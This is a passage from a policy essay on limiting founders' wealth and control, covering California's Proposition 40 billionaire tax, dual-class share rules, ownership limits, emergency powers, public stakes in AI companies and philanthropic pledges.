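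The tax applied to the whole fortune, including the first billion, at a rate that rose from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.02 billion would have paid 1 percent, or $10.2 million. Someone with $1.1 billion would have paid $55 million, more than half of their wealth above $1 billion. This gave people just above $1 billion a strong reason to make their fortunes look slightly smaller.

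### Valuing a founder's shares

The act valued publicly traded shares at their market price on 31 December 2026. This is simple, but it makes the tax owed depend partly on luck. In 2026, 5 percent of Musk's fortune was worth $66 billion at the June peak and less than $35 billion in August. An average price over several months would have been fairer.

Private companies have no daily share price, so the act valued them at book value (assets minus debts, as recorded in the company's accounts) plus 7.5 times average yearly profit. Under this formula, a company with a book value of $2 billion and an average profit of $400 million a year would be worth $5 billion. A founder who owned 40 percent would have a stake of $2 billion and owe $100 million.

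The formula works badly for AI start-ups, which often make losses while investors pay very high prices for their shares. Under the formula, a start-up with $1 billion in the bank and no profit would count as worth $1 billion even if investors had just valued it at $50 billion. The act therefore set a minimum value, based on any funding round or share sale within two years of the valuation date. This minimum could overtax a founder whose company had since lost most of its value, though the founder could submit an appraisal with "clear and convincing evidence" of a lower figure.

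Uneven valuation has helped end wealth taxes elsewhere. Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax in 1997, two years after its constitutional court objected that the state taxed shares at market value but land and buildings at much lower, outdated values.

One clause in the California act presumed that a founder's percentage ownership of a company was at least as large as their percentage of the votes. Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, warned that this could push the effective rate for some founders, including Google's Sergey Brin, far above 5 percent. For example, a founder with 3 percent of a $100 billion company and 30 percent of its votes would be taxed as if they owned $30 billion of it. The $1.5 billion bill would be half of what their stake is worth. The Tax Foundation, which opposes wealth taxes, argued that founders would have to sell large stakes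 to pay and might lose control of their companies. It noted that Huang would not have this problem because his votes match his stake.

Supporters of the tax, including Boll and colleagues, call this a misunderstanding. The text mostly supports them, since the clause is in a part of the act that excludes publicly traded assets. But high-vote shares such as Brin's do not trade on an exchange, so critics had some basis for their reading. Anthropic's founders would have been an extreme case. If the clause had applied to them, the state could have presumed that they owned at least 56 percent of the company instead of 13 percent, and billed each of them over $4 billion. An appraisal would probably have reduced the bill, because the share that gives them most of their votes earns no profits.

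As the critics read it, Proposition 40 would have been the only one of these taxes to depend on a founder's voting power as well as their wealth. Under the others, a founder pays the same whether their shares carry one vote or ten.

### Paying without cash

A founder whose wealth is in shares has to sell some, borrow, or use dividends to pay a wealth tax. Under Proposition 40, taxpayers could spread the bill over five yearly payments, with a charge of 7.5 percent a year on what they still owed. The charge would add about 15 percent to the total.

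The act gave another option to people whose tax bill was larger than all their traded assets. They could sign a contract giving the state 5 percent of whatever they later took out of their private shares. A founder whose $4 billion was all in one start-up could have paid nothing at first. The state would get $2 billion if the stake later sold for $40 billion, and nothing if the company failed. The contract would still apply if the founder left California or died. Such a contract removes the need to guess what a private company is worth, but the state might wait decades for its money. Founders with large holdings of traded shares could not use this option.

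A yearly federal tax would force much larger sales. At 5 percent, Musk would owe about $45 billion a year. To pay that and the capital gains tax on the shares he sold, he would need to sell about $59 billion of shares a year, nearly as much as SpaceX raised in its record offering.

If he paid the tax on his SpaceX stake by selling about 6.6 percent of his remaining shares each year, starting with those that carry one vote, he would keep a majority of the votes for about 18 years, not counting shares he has not yet earned. Even after losing that majority, he could choose most of the board through his ten-vote shares. Anthropic's founders can each give up 98 percent of their shares without losing their say in the company, so they could pay a wealth tax for decades before it affected their control.

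### How much would Proposition 40 have raised?

Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion from 2027 to 2031. ITEP, a research group that favours higher taxes on the rich, published that estimate. According to City Journal, a conservative magazine, the calculation started from about $2.2 trillion of wealth and assumed that avoidance would reduce it by about 10 percent.

Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion, mainly because some of the largest taxpayers seemed to have left already. City Journal lists six people who had publicly left by 1 January 2026, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel. Together they had an estimated $536 billion. In *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, the researchers calculate that these departures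 and some smaller corrections would reduce the revenue to $67.5 billion. To reach $40 billion, they assume, based on European evidence, that the full response was nearly double what the press had reported.

That last step is doubtful. People who left after 1 January would still have owed the tax, so the extra departures must have happened before then without anyone noticing. The two Google founders held most of the wealth known to have left, so dozens of less wealthy billionaires would have had to leave quietly to match their fortunes.

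It is also unclear whether Page and Brin had legally stopped being residents, which state officials would have had to decide. In July 2026, Boll and colleagues still counted both as residents and described them as considering a move. Brin's fortune was nearly $300 billion, so his bill alone would have been about $15 billion. That is roughly a seventh of what supporters hoped to raise, so the revenue from a tax on very large fortunes can depend on one or two people.

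The two sides also disagreed about how much future income tax California would lose if billionaires left. The Hoover Institution reports Rauh's estimate that the state would end up $25 billion worse off overall. Boll and colleagues estimate that California's billionaires together pay only $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, because they sell few shares and receive small dividends. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin each received only a $1 salary from Google's parent company and paid 13.3 cents in tax on it.

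The forecasts diverge so much because the result depends on both how much the tax raises and how much annual revenue it drives away. At a discount rate of 3 percent, losing $1 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing about $33 billion today. If the tax raised $40 billion and drove away $2 billion a year, the state would lose about $27 billion overall, close to Rauh's result. If it raised $100 billion, the state would roughly break even if every billionaire left for good, which is very unlikely.

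California's neutral Legislative Analyst predicted that the tax would raise "tens of billions of dollars" and reduce income tax revenue by probably less than $1 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. CalTax, a taxpayers' association that campaigned against the measure, reports a much larger yearly loss in *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*, citing a study by Jared Walczak. That loss is larger than the total state income tax that Boll and colleagues estimate billionaires pay.

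### How rich people respond

Most studies find that rich people rarely move because of taxes. A 2016 study by Cristobal Young and colleagues used 13 years of data on every American who reported an income of $1 million or more. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of all taxpayers. Many high earners are doctors, lawyers or executives with jobs and clients in one place.

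Billionaires seem to be more mobile. Until 2001 a federal tax credit cancelled out state estate taxes, so these taxes gave the very rich no reason to prefer one state to another. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that after Congress phased out the credit, the number of people on the Forbes 400 list living in states with an estate tax fell by 35 percent relative to other states. But they calculated that most states still gained more from taxing the estates of billionaires who stayed than they lost in income tax from those who left.

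People who stay can also report less income. In 2012 California raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points. Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that about an extra 0.8 percent of the affected residents left. Their departures and the lower income reported by those who stayed wiped out about 45 percent of the expected revenue in the first year and 61 percent within two years.

Evidence on wealth taxes comes mainly from Europe. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied Swedish and Danish records from before and after both countries changed and abolished their wealth taxes. They estimated that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run, and changes total employment and investment by less than a tenth of a percent. In Spain, most regions kept a wealth tax after 2011 but Madrid did not. David Agrawal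 and colleagues found that Madrid's wealthy population grew by 10 percent relative to other regions within five years. Madrid is the closer comparison for California, since moving to Nevada or Texas is far easier than moving abroad.

Marius Brülhart and colleagues compared Swiss cantons, which set their own wealth taxes and change them at different times. They found that when a canton cuts its rate by one percentage point, the wealth residents report rises by at least 43 percent after six years. In the two cantons they examined most closely, people moving in explained about a quarter of the effect, and higher house prices a fifth. Much of the rest was probably wealth that people had previously hidden, because extra saving could explain only a little of it. Taken literally, the result implies that a 2 percent tax would halve reported wealth.

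American founders would find it much harder to hide their shares than Swiss taxpayers do. Swiss banks do not report clients' holdings to the cantons, whereas US companies must disclose what their founders own. Boll and colleagues calculate that these disclosures cover 65 percent of California billionaires' wealth.

These studies average over large numbers of people, so they are a poor guide to a tax where a few people matter so much. The six who publicly left California were about 2 percent of its billionaires, in line with the Scandinavian estimate, but they owned about a quarter of the wealth. After Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent in 2022, more than 30 very rich residents left within the year, according to the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*. They were a tiny fraction of wealthy Norwegians but included some of the country's largest taxpayers. Norway has since tightened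 its tax on the unrealised gains of people who leave.

Sweden gave in to such a threat in 1997, when Stefan Persson, the largest shareholder in the clothing company H&M, was ready to emigrate. It exempted the main owners of listed companies, including the richest founders, from its wealth tax. Other wealthy Swedes continued to pay the tax for another decade.

The effect of wealth taxes on investment is less clear. In Norway, Marie Bjørneby and colleagues found no sign that taxing owners reduced employment in the private companies they controlled. Janis Berzins and colleagues, also using Norwegian data, found that such companies paid higher dividends when their owners' wealth tax rose, and then grew more slowly. These findings may both be right, for different kinds of companies. The founder of a listed company can sell shares to pay a tax without taking money out of the company, but a founder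 who cannot sell may have to take cash out of the business, which is why the deferral contract in Proposition 40 mattered.

### The campaign against it

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Opponents had spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Brin had given over $57 million of that by the time the state printed its voter guide.

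If the tax would have cost billionaires $100 billion, spending $378 million to oppose it made financial sense even if that raised the chance of defeating it by only 0.4 percentage points.

Besides buying advertisements, Brin, the venture capitalist John Doerr and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, funded rival ballot measures. Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, reports that these measures forced the union to spend most of its money on collecting signatures, leaving little to answer the opposition's advertising. Proposition 41 would have banned exemptions from the state's spending limit for new state taxes, such as the one in Proposition 40, according to GrowSF's *Proposition 41*. Proposition 42 prohibited wealth taxes altogether. If either had won more votes than Proposition 40, a court might have struck down the tax even after voters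 approved it.

Much of the advertising misleadingly described the tax as a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement savings. The act exempted pensions and most retirement accounts, and counted tax-free Roth accounts only above $10 million and only for billionaires. The legislature could have amended the act by a two-thirds vote, but the accompanying constitutional change authorised only a one-time tax on billionaires. A later ballot measure could still have proposed a broader tax.

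### Did the money decide the result?

Support for Proposition 40 fell by six points in the last two months of the campaign, according to *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026), an analysis by the news site CalMatters that Lost Coast Outpost republished. The measure lost by less than six points, so the opposition's campaign changed the outcome if it caused even half of the fall.

The same election also gives reasons to doubt this. California voters tend to reject new taxes (Christopher, 2026, *5 tax measures are on the California ballot*), so a defeat would have been fairly likely anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure from early on, as did the main teachers' union and Planned Parenthood. The political scientist Thad Kousser called reserving nearly all the money for healthcare an unforced error, since schools and other services would suffer if billionaires left. Voters also rejected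 Proposition 41, one of the donors' own measures.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 after a $378 million campaign against it, yet the same voters approved Proposition 3, which makes an existing tax on high incomes permanent. So most of them were willing to tax rich people. Proposition 3 continued a familiar tax, while Proposition 40 would have created a new one, and that alone could explain part of the difference. But the donors also had much less reason to fight Proposition 3. State income tax costs the four richest Californians only about 0.07 percent of their wealth a year, compared with 5 percent under Proposition 40.

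Money may also work better on ballot measures than in the candidate races where Musk's donations failed. As in primaries, voters have no party label to guide them and often know little about the details. In a 1999 study of American ballot measures, Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups' money was much more effective at blocking proposals than at passing them. The narrow win for Proposition 42 is a partial exception. The campaign probably made a close defeat more likely and may well have decided the result, but one election cannot show how many votes the campaign moved.

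The opposition campaign did not depend on any single donor. Even without the $57 million Brin had given by the time the guide appeared, opponents would have outspent supporters by more than eight to one.

### Proposition 42 and the next attempt

Proposition 42 passed with 51.3 percent of the vote. It bans new state taxes on owning business interests, intellectual property and financial assets, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that donors, mainly billionaires, gave $159 million to support the measure. They note that it stops Democrats who disliked the details of Proposition 40 from passing a better-designed wealth tax in the legislature.

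Proposition 42 is part of the state constitution, so legislators cannot repeal it on their own. Voters can amend the constitution by a simple majority, and SEIU-UHW says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund healthcare. The next measure would have to override Proposition 42 as well as create a tax.

It would also have to deal with the new limits on retroactive taxes. Roosevelt Forward's *California is putting billionaires on defense (with Emmanuel Saez)* (2026) praised Proposition 40 for fixing residency at the start of 2026, so that nobody could avoid the tax by moving later in the year. Without an early residency date, billionaires could wait to see whether a tax was likely to pass and leave before it took effect.

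Proposition 42 does not affect federal taxes, which Americans owe wherever they live. Rich people who give up their citizenship generally have to pay tax on their unrealised gains. A federal wealth tax would therefore avoid the problem of people moving out of state, which was the main reason the California forecasts differed. It would also apply to Musk, whom the state's tax would have missed.

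## Rules on what one person may own or control

Even a 5 percent yearly wealth tax would leave Musk in control of SpaceX for many years. Other measures leave the fortune alone and instead limit the founder's control of the company or reduce people's dependence on it. A founder is a single point of failure when a vital function depends on them, no substitute can act in time, and nobody can overrule them. Each of these measures can remove one of those conditions. But the power a founder loses passes to someone else, who may be no easier to overrule.

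### Expiry dates for founders' votes

An expiry date, or sunset, turns a founder's high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years. This gives the founder time to build the company before other shareholders can overrule them. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require new dual-class companies to set a limit of seven years or less. Neither exchange did, though some companies set a limit voluntarily.

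Twilio, whose software sends text messages for other businesses, went public in 2016 with a seven-year limit on extra voting rights. Those held by its co-founder and chief executive, Jeff Lawson, ended in June 2023. Activist investors pressed for changes, and he resigned in January 2024. Twilio kept operating under a new chief executive.

In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared dual-class companies that give founders extra votes permanently with those that set an expiry date. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to the others. Few companies in his data were that old, and founders who accept a limit may differ from those who refuse one.

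Any fixed date for ending a founder's control is arbitrary, and it could fall in the middle of a ten-year rocket programme. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel suggested in 2017 that shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend that control. A founder who was still doing well would then have a good chance of keeping it.

Countries also compete for listings, which makes strict rules hard to keep. In 2021 Britain let dual-class companies into the top tier of the London market, provided the extra votes ended after five years. It dropped the time limit for founders in 2024.

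Some companies tie the expiry to an event instead, such as the founder's death or departure. Anthropic's founders lose their special vote if too few of them remain. For a company that others depend on, a clause covering death and incapacity, which SpaceX lacks, may matter more than an expiry date because it stops control from passing to heirs who have never run a company.

### One share, one vote

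A stricter rule would ban extra votes altogether. From 1926 the New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies with non-voting ordinary shares, but it relaxed this policy in the 1980s, when companies could move to rival exchanges. In 1988 the SEC barred listed companies from taking votes away from existing shareholders. A federal court struck the rule down two years later because the SEC had exceeded its powers. A general ban would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

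If each SpaceX share carried one vote, Musk would have about 46 percent of the votes, including restricted shares he has not yet earned. He could lose a vote only if more than nine-tenths of the other shares opposed him. His control would depend on his performance and reputation, as Jensen Huang's does at Nvidia.

The rule would change Anthropic much more. Its founders would have 13 percent of the votes, while Amazon and Google, whose shares now carry almost no votes, would together have about 29 percent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would lose its right to choose most of the directors. Power would shift from seven founders and a trust to two much larger technology companies, one of which competes directly with Anthropic.

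At most large American companies without a controlling founder, the biggest shareholders are the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that these three cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and that their share could reach 40 percent within two decades. The Harvard law professor John Coates has warned that about a dozen people could gain practical power over most listed American companies.

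No asset manager has a majority at these companies, so each needs the others or many smaller shareholders to win a vote, and none of them can order an engineer to switch off a satellite network. The danger is closer to a common-cause failure, because a small team at each firm sets voting policy for thousands of companies, and the three teams could make the same mistake. All three firms have begun to let some clients choose how to vote, which spreads the power a little.

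### Ownership limits in particular industries

Governments have often limited how much one owner may hold in industries they consider too important for a few owners to control. Broadcasting rules are meant to ensure that the public can get its news elsewhere if one owner misuses a station. In the United States, no company may own television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of households, although the counting method lets some owners reach more.

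From 1975 the United States also generally barred anyone from owning a daily newspaper and a television station in the same city. Rupert Murdoch, who owned the New York Post, bought a New York television station in 1986 and had to sell the newspaper two years later. In 1993 the regulator let him buy the newspaper back because it was about to close. The case shows the main difficulty with such limits: the only person willing to rescue a business may be someone they bar from owning it. The regulator dropped the rule in 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2021.

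Limits on broadcast ownership work through licences, which a regulator can refuse. X and Grok need no licence, so no similar limit stops Musk from owning both. A limit for social media would have to cap the number of users one owner reaches, and a platform can pass any cap by becoming popular.

Canada bars anyone from owning more than 20 percent of any class of voting shares in a bank with equity of C$12 billion or more. Smaller banks can have a controlling owner, so a founder can still start one and run it for years. The same rule at SpaceX would cut Musk's share of the votes from about 84 percent to 20 percent, so other shareholders could overrule him.

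Since 1956, American law has generally barred a company that controls a bank from also owning other kinds of business, such as a carmaker. A similar rule could stop trouble at one of a founder's companies from spreading to another. For example, a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's accounts over fines that X owed. However, the banking rule mainly restricts companies, not individuals who own shares directly, so a copy of it would not have stopped Musk from controlling both Starlink and X.

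The United States broke up electricity groups whose structure, much like dual-class shares, let someone control a company while owning little of it. Samuel Insull and others built these groups in the 1920s by having companies buy controlling stakes in other companies. If a person owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third, that person controls the third with about an eighth of its value. By 1932 eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry. Insull's group collapsed that year and wiped out the savings of many thousands of investors, though the power stations kept running.

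A 1935 US law restricted each utility group to a single connected system and limited the layers of holding companies above it. Over the next two decades, the number of registered groups fell from more than 200 to 18. Congress repealed the law in 2005. Supporters of the repeal argued that the restrictions discouraged investment in the grid. The record at least shows that a government can break up concentrated control of an essential service without interrupting the service.

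### Backup suppliers and emergency powers

None of these limits would have stopped the reported Starlink order of 2022, because a chief executive can give such an order without owning any shares. To protect itself against one, an army needs either another network or someone with the authority to countermand the order at once.

American law already makes it policy to have at least two families of rockets for national security launches. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned missions among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). But a contract with a second supplier provides no protection until that supplier can do the work, and SpaceX still flew nearly all of that year's medium and heavy missions, partly because United Launch Alliance's new rocket was late.

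Backups cost money even when nobody uses them. Suppose an outage would cost $20 billion and a lone supplier has a 5 percent chance of causing one each year. If a second supplier could take over at once, and a tenth of failures hit both, the yearly chance of an outage would fall to about 0.7 percent. The backup would be worth up to $860 million a year, but a government that always buys from the cheapest bidder will never pay for it.

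For some services, the authorities can take over a failing company. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, a federal agency took charge, and depositors could reach their money on Monday. Britain has a similar procedure for energy suppliers, which it used in November 2021 for Bulb, a company with about 1.5 million customers. Public money kept Bulb running until a competitor took it over.

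But these procedures usually begin when a company runs out of money, and a rich founder's company could be solvent when he orders it to stop serving someone. The rule for American telephone companies is a better model, because they have long needed the regulator's permission to stop serving a community. SpaceX's contracts could include a similar rule, with enough notice for customers to find a substitute and a court or agency able to keep the service running until they do. Dragon's customers would need years of notice, and the 90 days Anthropic has for its rented chips is probably too short.

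Presidents have stronger powers in an emergency. During the First World War the US government ran the railways and the telephone network. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no legal authority. A government that wants to be able to take over a satellite network or a data centre quickly would be wise to pass a law authorising it in advance.

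Such powers transfer the ability to shut off a service from the founder to the president. If the officials who blamed the White House for the Starshield limits of October 2026 were right, the danger to Ukraine came from the government. An emergency law could reduce that risk by letting officials order a company to continue a service but not to shut one off, or by requiring a judge to approve any shutoff within days.

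### Public stakes in AI companies

Politicians and AI companies have both proposed giving the public a share of AI companies, but they disagree about whether that share should carry votes. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, of 50 percent of the equity of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The shares and their voting rights would go to a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion.

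A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments.

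The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. It could not sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. If the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends a year to cover the payout. Roll Call reports that Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not currently profitable.

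OpenAI has offered much less. In July 2026 it was in early talks to give the government a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $850 billion and Anthropic $1.1 trillion, a 5 percent stake in each would total about $290 per American. At the 5 percent payout rate in the Sanders bill, each person would receive about $14 a year.

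The idea grew out of an OpenAI policy paper from the spring, in which the company proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder notes that OpenAI named itself among the few firms where the gains might concentrate. The fund would own a broad mix of assets, not only AI companies, so it would be less exposed to a fall in AI shares than the one Sanders proposes.

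President Trump has also discussed voluntary government stakes in AI companies. The government took shares in Intel and IBM before it approached AI companies, according to Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. It holds about 10 percent of Intel but has little say there, because it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials also discussed putting AI shares into the "Trump Accounts" that the government opens for children.

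The table estimates the founders' votes under several rules. The SpaceX figures include restricted shares that Musk has not yet earned but exclude his options. The 5 percent row assumes the companies issue new one-vote shares, and the last row assumes the fund receives half of every class.

| Rule | Musk's votes at SpaceX | The seven founders' votes at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 84% | At least 56% |
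| 5 percent public stake | 83% | At least 56% |
| One share, one vote | 46% | 13% |
| Canada's 20 percent limit for banks | 20% | 20%, if the law treated them as one owner |
| Sanders bill | 42%, in the AI business only | At least 28%, if the tax reached their special share |

A 5 percent stake would spread some of the profits but remove none of the three conditions. The Sanders bill would let someone overrule the founders, but only in AI. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations, and the public would get shares only in the AI part. Musk's control of Starlink and Dragon, which armies and astronauts depend on, would not change.

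Critics object to the government becoming a shareholder. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government with shares would tend to protect established companies and well-connected ones. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. The Sanders fund would hold a far larger stake, and citizens who relied on its payments might oppose safety rules that reduced those payments.

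Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to offer shares as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A regulator that delayed a dangerous model would also reduce the value of the public's shares.

The commission would itself come close to being a single point of failure, the danger its supporters see in founders, because four of its seven members could direct half the votes at every leading American AI company. Musk, Altman and Anthropic's founders make decisions separately, so they can at least make different mistakes. The limit on party membership helps only if commissioners can safely defy the president, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. The commission may never start work, since affected companies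 or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, avoids much of this problem by barring itself from holding more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. It can share in profits and oppose managers, but it cannot run the companies it invests in. In November 2025 it voted against Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the package passed with more than three-quarters of the votes.

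Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund the company has created. The board may add up to 2 percent each time the share price rises another 50 percent. For the first addition, the shares would have to trade above $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 days. The fund's stake was worth about $78 billion on 4 December.

The public has no control over this fund. It is a subsidiary of Anthropic, and the company's board decides for now who gets the money, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) found in the share-offering documents. The fund's shares carry almost no votes, and Anthropic has ruled out using them for lobbying or political giving. But the directors could still end up controlling one of the largest sources of charitable money in the world.

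### How companies would be run under a wealth cap

Claassen and Robeyns (2024) argue in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?* that founders could keep control of their companies under such a cap if the law separated the right to vote from the right to profits. The founder would keep shares with votes and hand over shares that only earn money. Without that separation, a limit of €10 million would force the sole owner of a company worth €50 million to part with 80 percent of it, and the new owners could outvote them.

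Under one proposal, the state could take a founder's profit shares as tax and put them in a public fund that pays dividends to citizens. Alternatively, the founder could give them to a foundation or to the company's workers. Either way, the founder could keep running the business, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta with 61 percent of the votes and 13 percent of the profit rights.

This deals with the complaint that a cap would destroy companies, but it protects the power that makes a founder a single point of failure. Mike Huben, a reader of the essay, pointed out that whoever controls a corporation can still use its money to influence government. Robeyns replied that the essay addressed only whether private companies could exist under a cap.

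Another reader, MM, thought this would create managers nobody could dismiss. They would have even less to lose from a mistake than today's controlling founders. At SpaceX's October value of about $1.9 trillion, a decision that destroyed $10 billion of the company's value would cost a founder with a $10 million stake about $53,000.

Claassen and Robeyns go further at the end of their essay and ask why founders should keep control once others receive the profits. They would prefer to share the votes among workers, customers and others whom the company affects. Sharing the votes would let someone overrule the founder, but it does not follow from a wealth cap, and a country could adopt it without one.

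### Employees and foundations as owners

Employee ownership spreads profits more reliably than it spreads control. About 6,500 American share plans hold $2.1 trillion for 14 million workers. But in private companies a trustee votes the workers' shares on most questions, and the company's board usually chooses the trustee.

A founder can own little of a company and still have power over its decisions. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese technology company Huawei, holds less than 1 percent of its shares but can veto important decisions. Huawei describes itself as employee-owned, but Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that the employees have a profit-sharing contract rather than ownership, because a trade union committee holds their shares.

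Employees who can vote may not want to restrain a founder. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They also had other reasons to support him, including loyalty and anger at the board's silence. Still, a check on a founder is weak if everyone who can use it loses money when the founder leaves.

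Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others and replace their managers less often. This stability helps customers who depend on the companies, but the low turnover could also mean that foundations tolerate bad managers.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77 percent of Novo Nordisk's votes through a holding company, though it owns only about 28 percent of the shares. In October 2025, after a dispute with the foundation over how fast to change the board, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over. The foundation's majority let it overrule the directors and left other shareholders without enough votes to block it.

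Founders can also keep a place on the new owner's board. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the clothing company Patagonia. A trust received 2 percent of the shares and all the votes, and a non-profit received the other 98 percent. The family gave up the money but helps direct the trust. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board, and after the 2025 restructuring nearly the same people sat on both boards.

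Since 1969, American law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's votes. Musk already exceeds that limit at SpaceX, so a private foundation that he funded would normally have to sell all but a small part of any SpaceX shares within five years. Patagonia's owners avoided the rule by using a trust and a different type of non-profit.

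### Pledges to give the money away

Amodei writes that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power." The pledge by Anthropic's founders is not legally binding and would let them keep their controlling vote, although they separately gave up some power by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors.

A founder can give away shares and still vote them. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, worth about $420 million on 4 December, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them under proxy agreements. The shares are too few to affect control of Anthropic, but the same method would matter if all seven founders used it for most of their holdings.

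The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Musk, Zuckerberg and Ellison have signed. The investor Peter Thiel reportedly urged Musk to abandon the promise (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

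In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, examined the 57 Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. By its count, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had kept the pledge. The combined wealth of the 32 who were still billionaires had risen by 283 percent, or 166 percent after inflation. The others can still keep the pledge by giving the money in their wills.

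Anthropic's founders promised a larger fraction before their shares could be sold on an exchange. Nobody can yet judge how well they will keep that promise. They could make it firmer by transferring the shares now, irrevocably and without proxy agreements. Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, secretly moved his stake to a foundation in 1984, when he was 53. The foundation gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020.

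### When the foundation becomes the powerful one

A large foundation can create the same dependence that its founder's gift was supposed to end. The Gates Foundation has supplied roughly a tenth of the World Health Organization's money in recent years. Other donors could probably replace that money, but the foundation matters much more in particular fields. In 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling a diversity of views among scientists.

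Nobody elects a foundation's trustees, and there may be very few of them. When Buffett resigned in June 2021, the Gates Foundation's only remaining trustees were Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, who were getting divorced. The foundation added four people to its board in early 2022. It now plans to spend all its money and close by the end of 2045, which puts a time limit on its influence like the one investors want on founders' votes. Anthropic's founders could set a similar deadline for spending their gifts, but they would then have to find worthwhile uses for more than $100 billion within a few decades.
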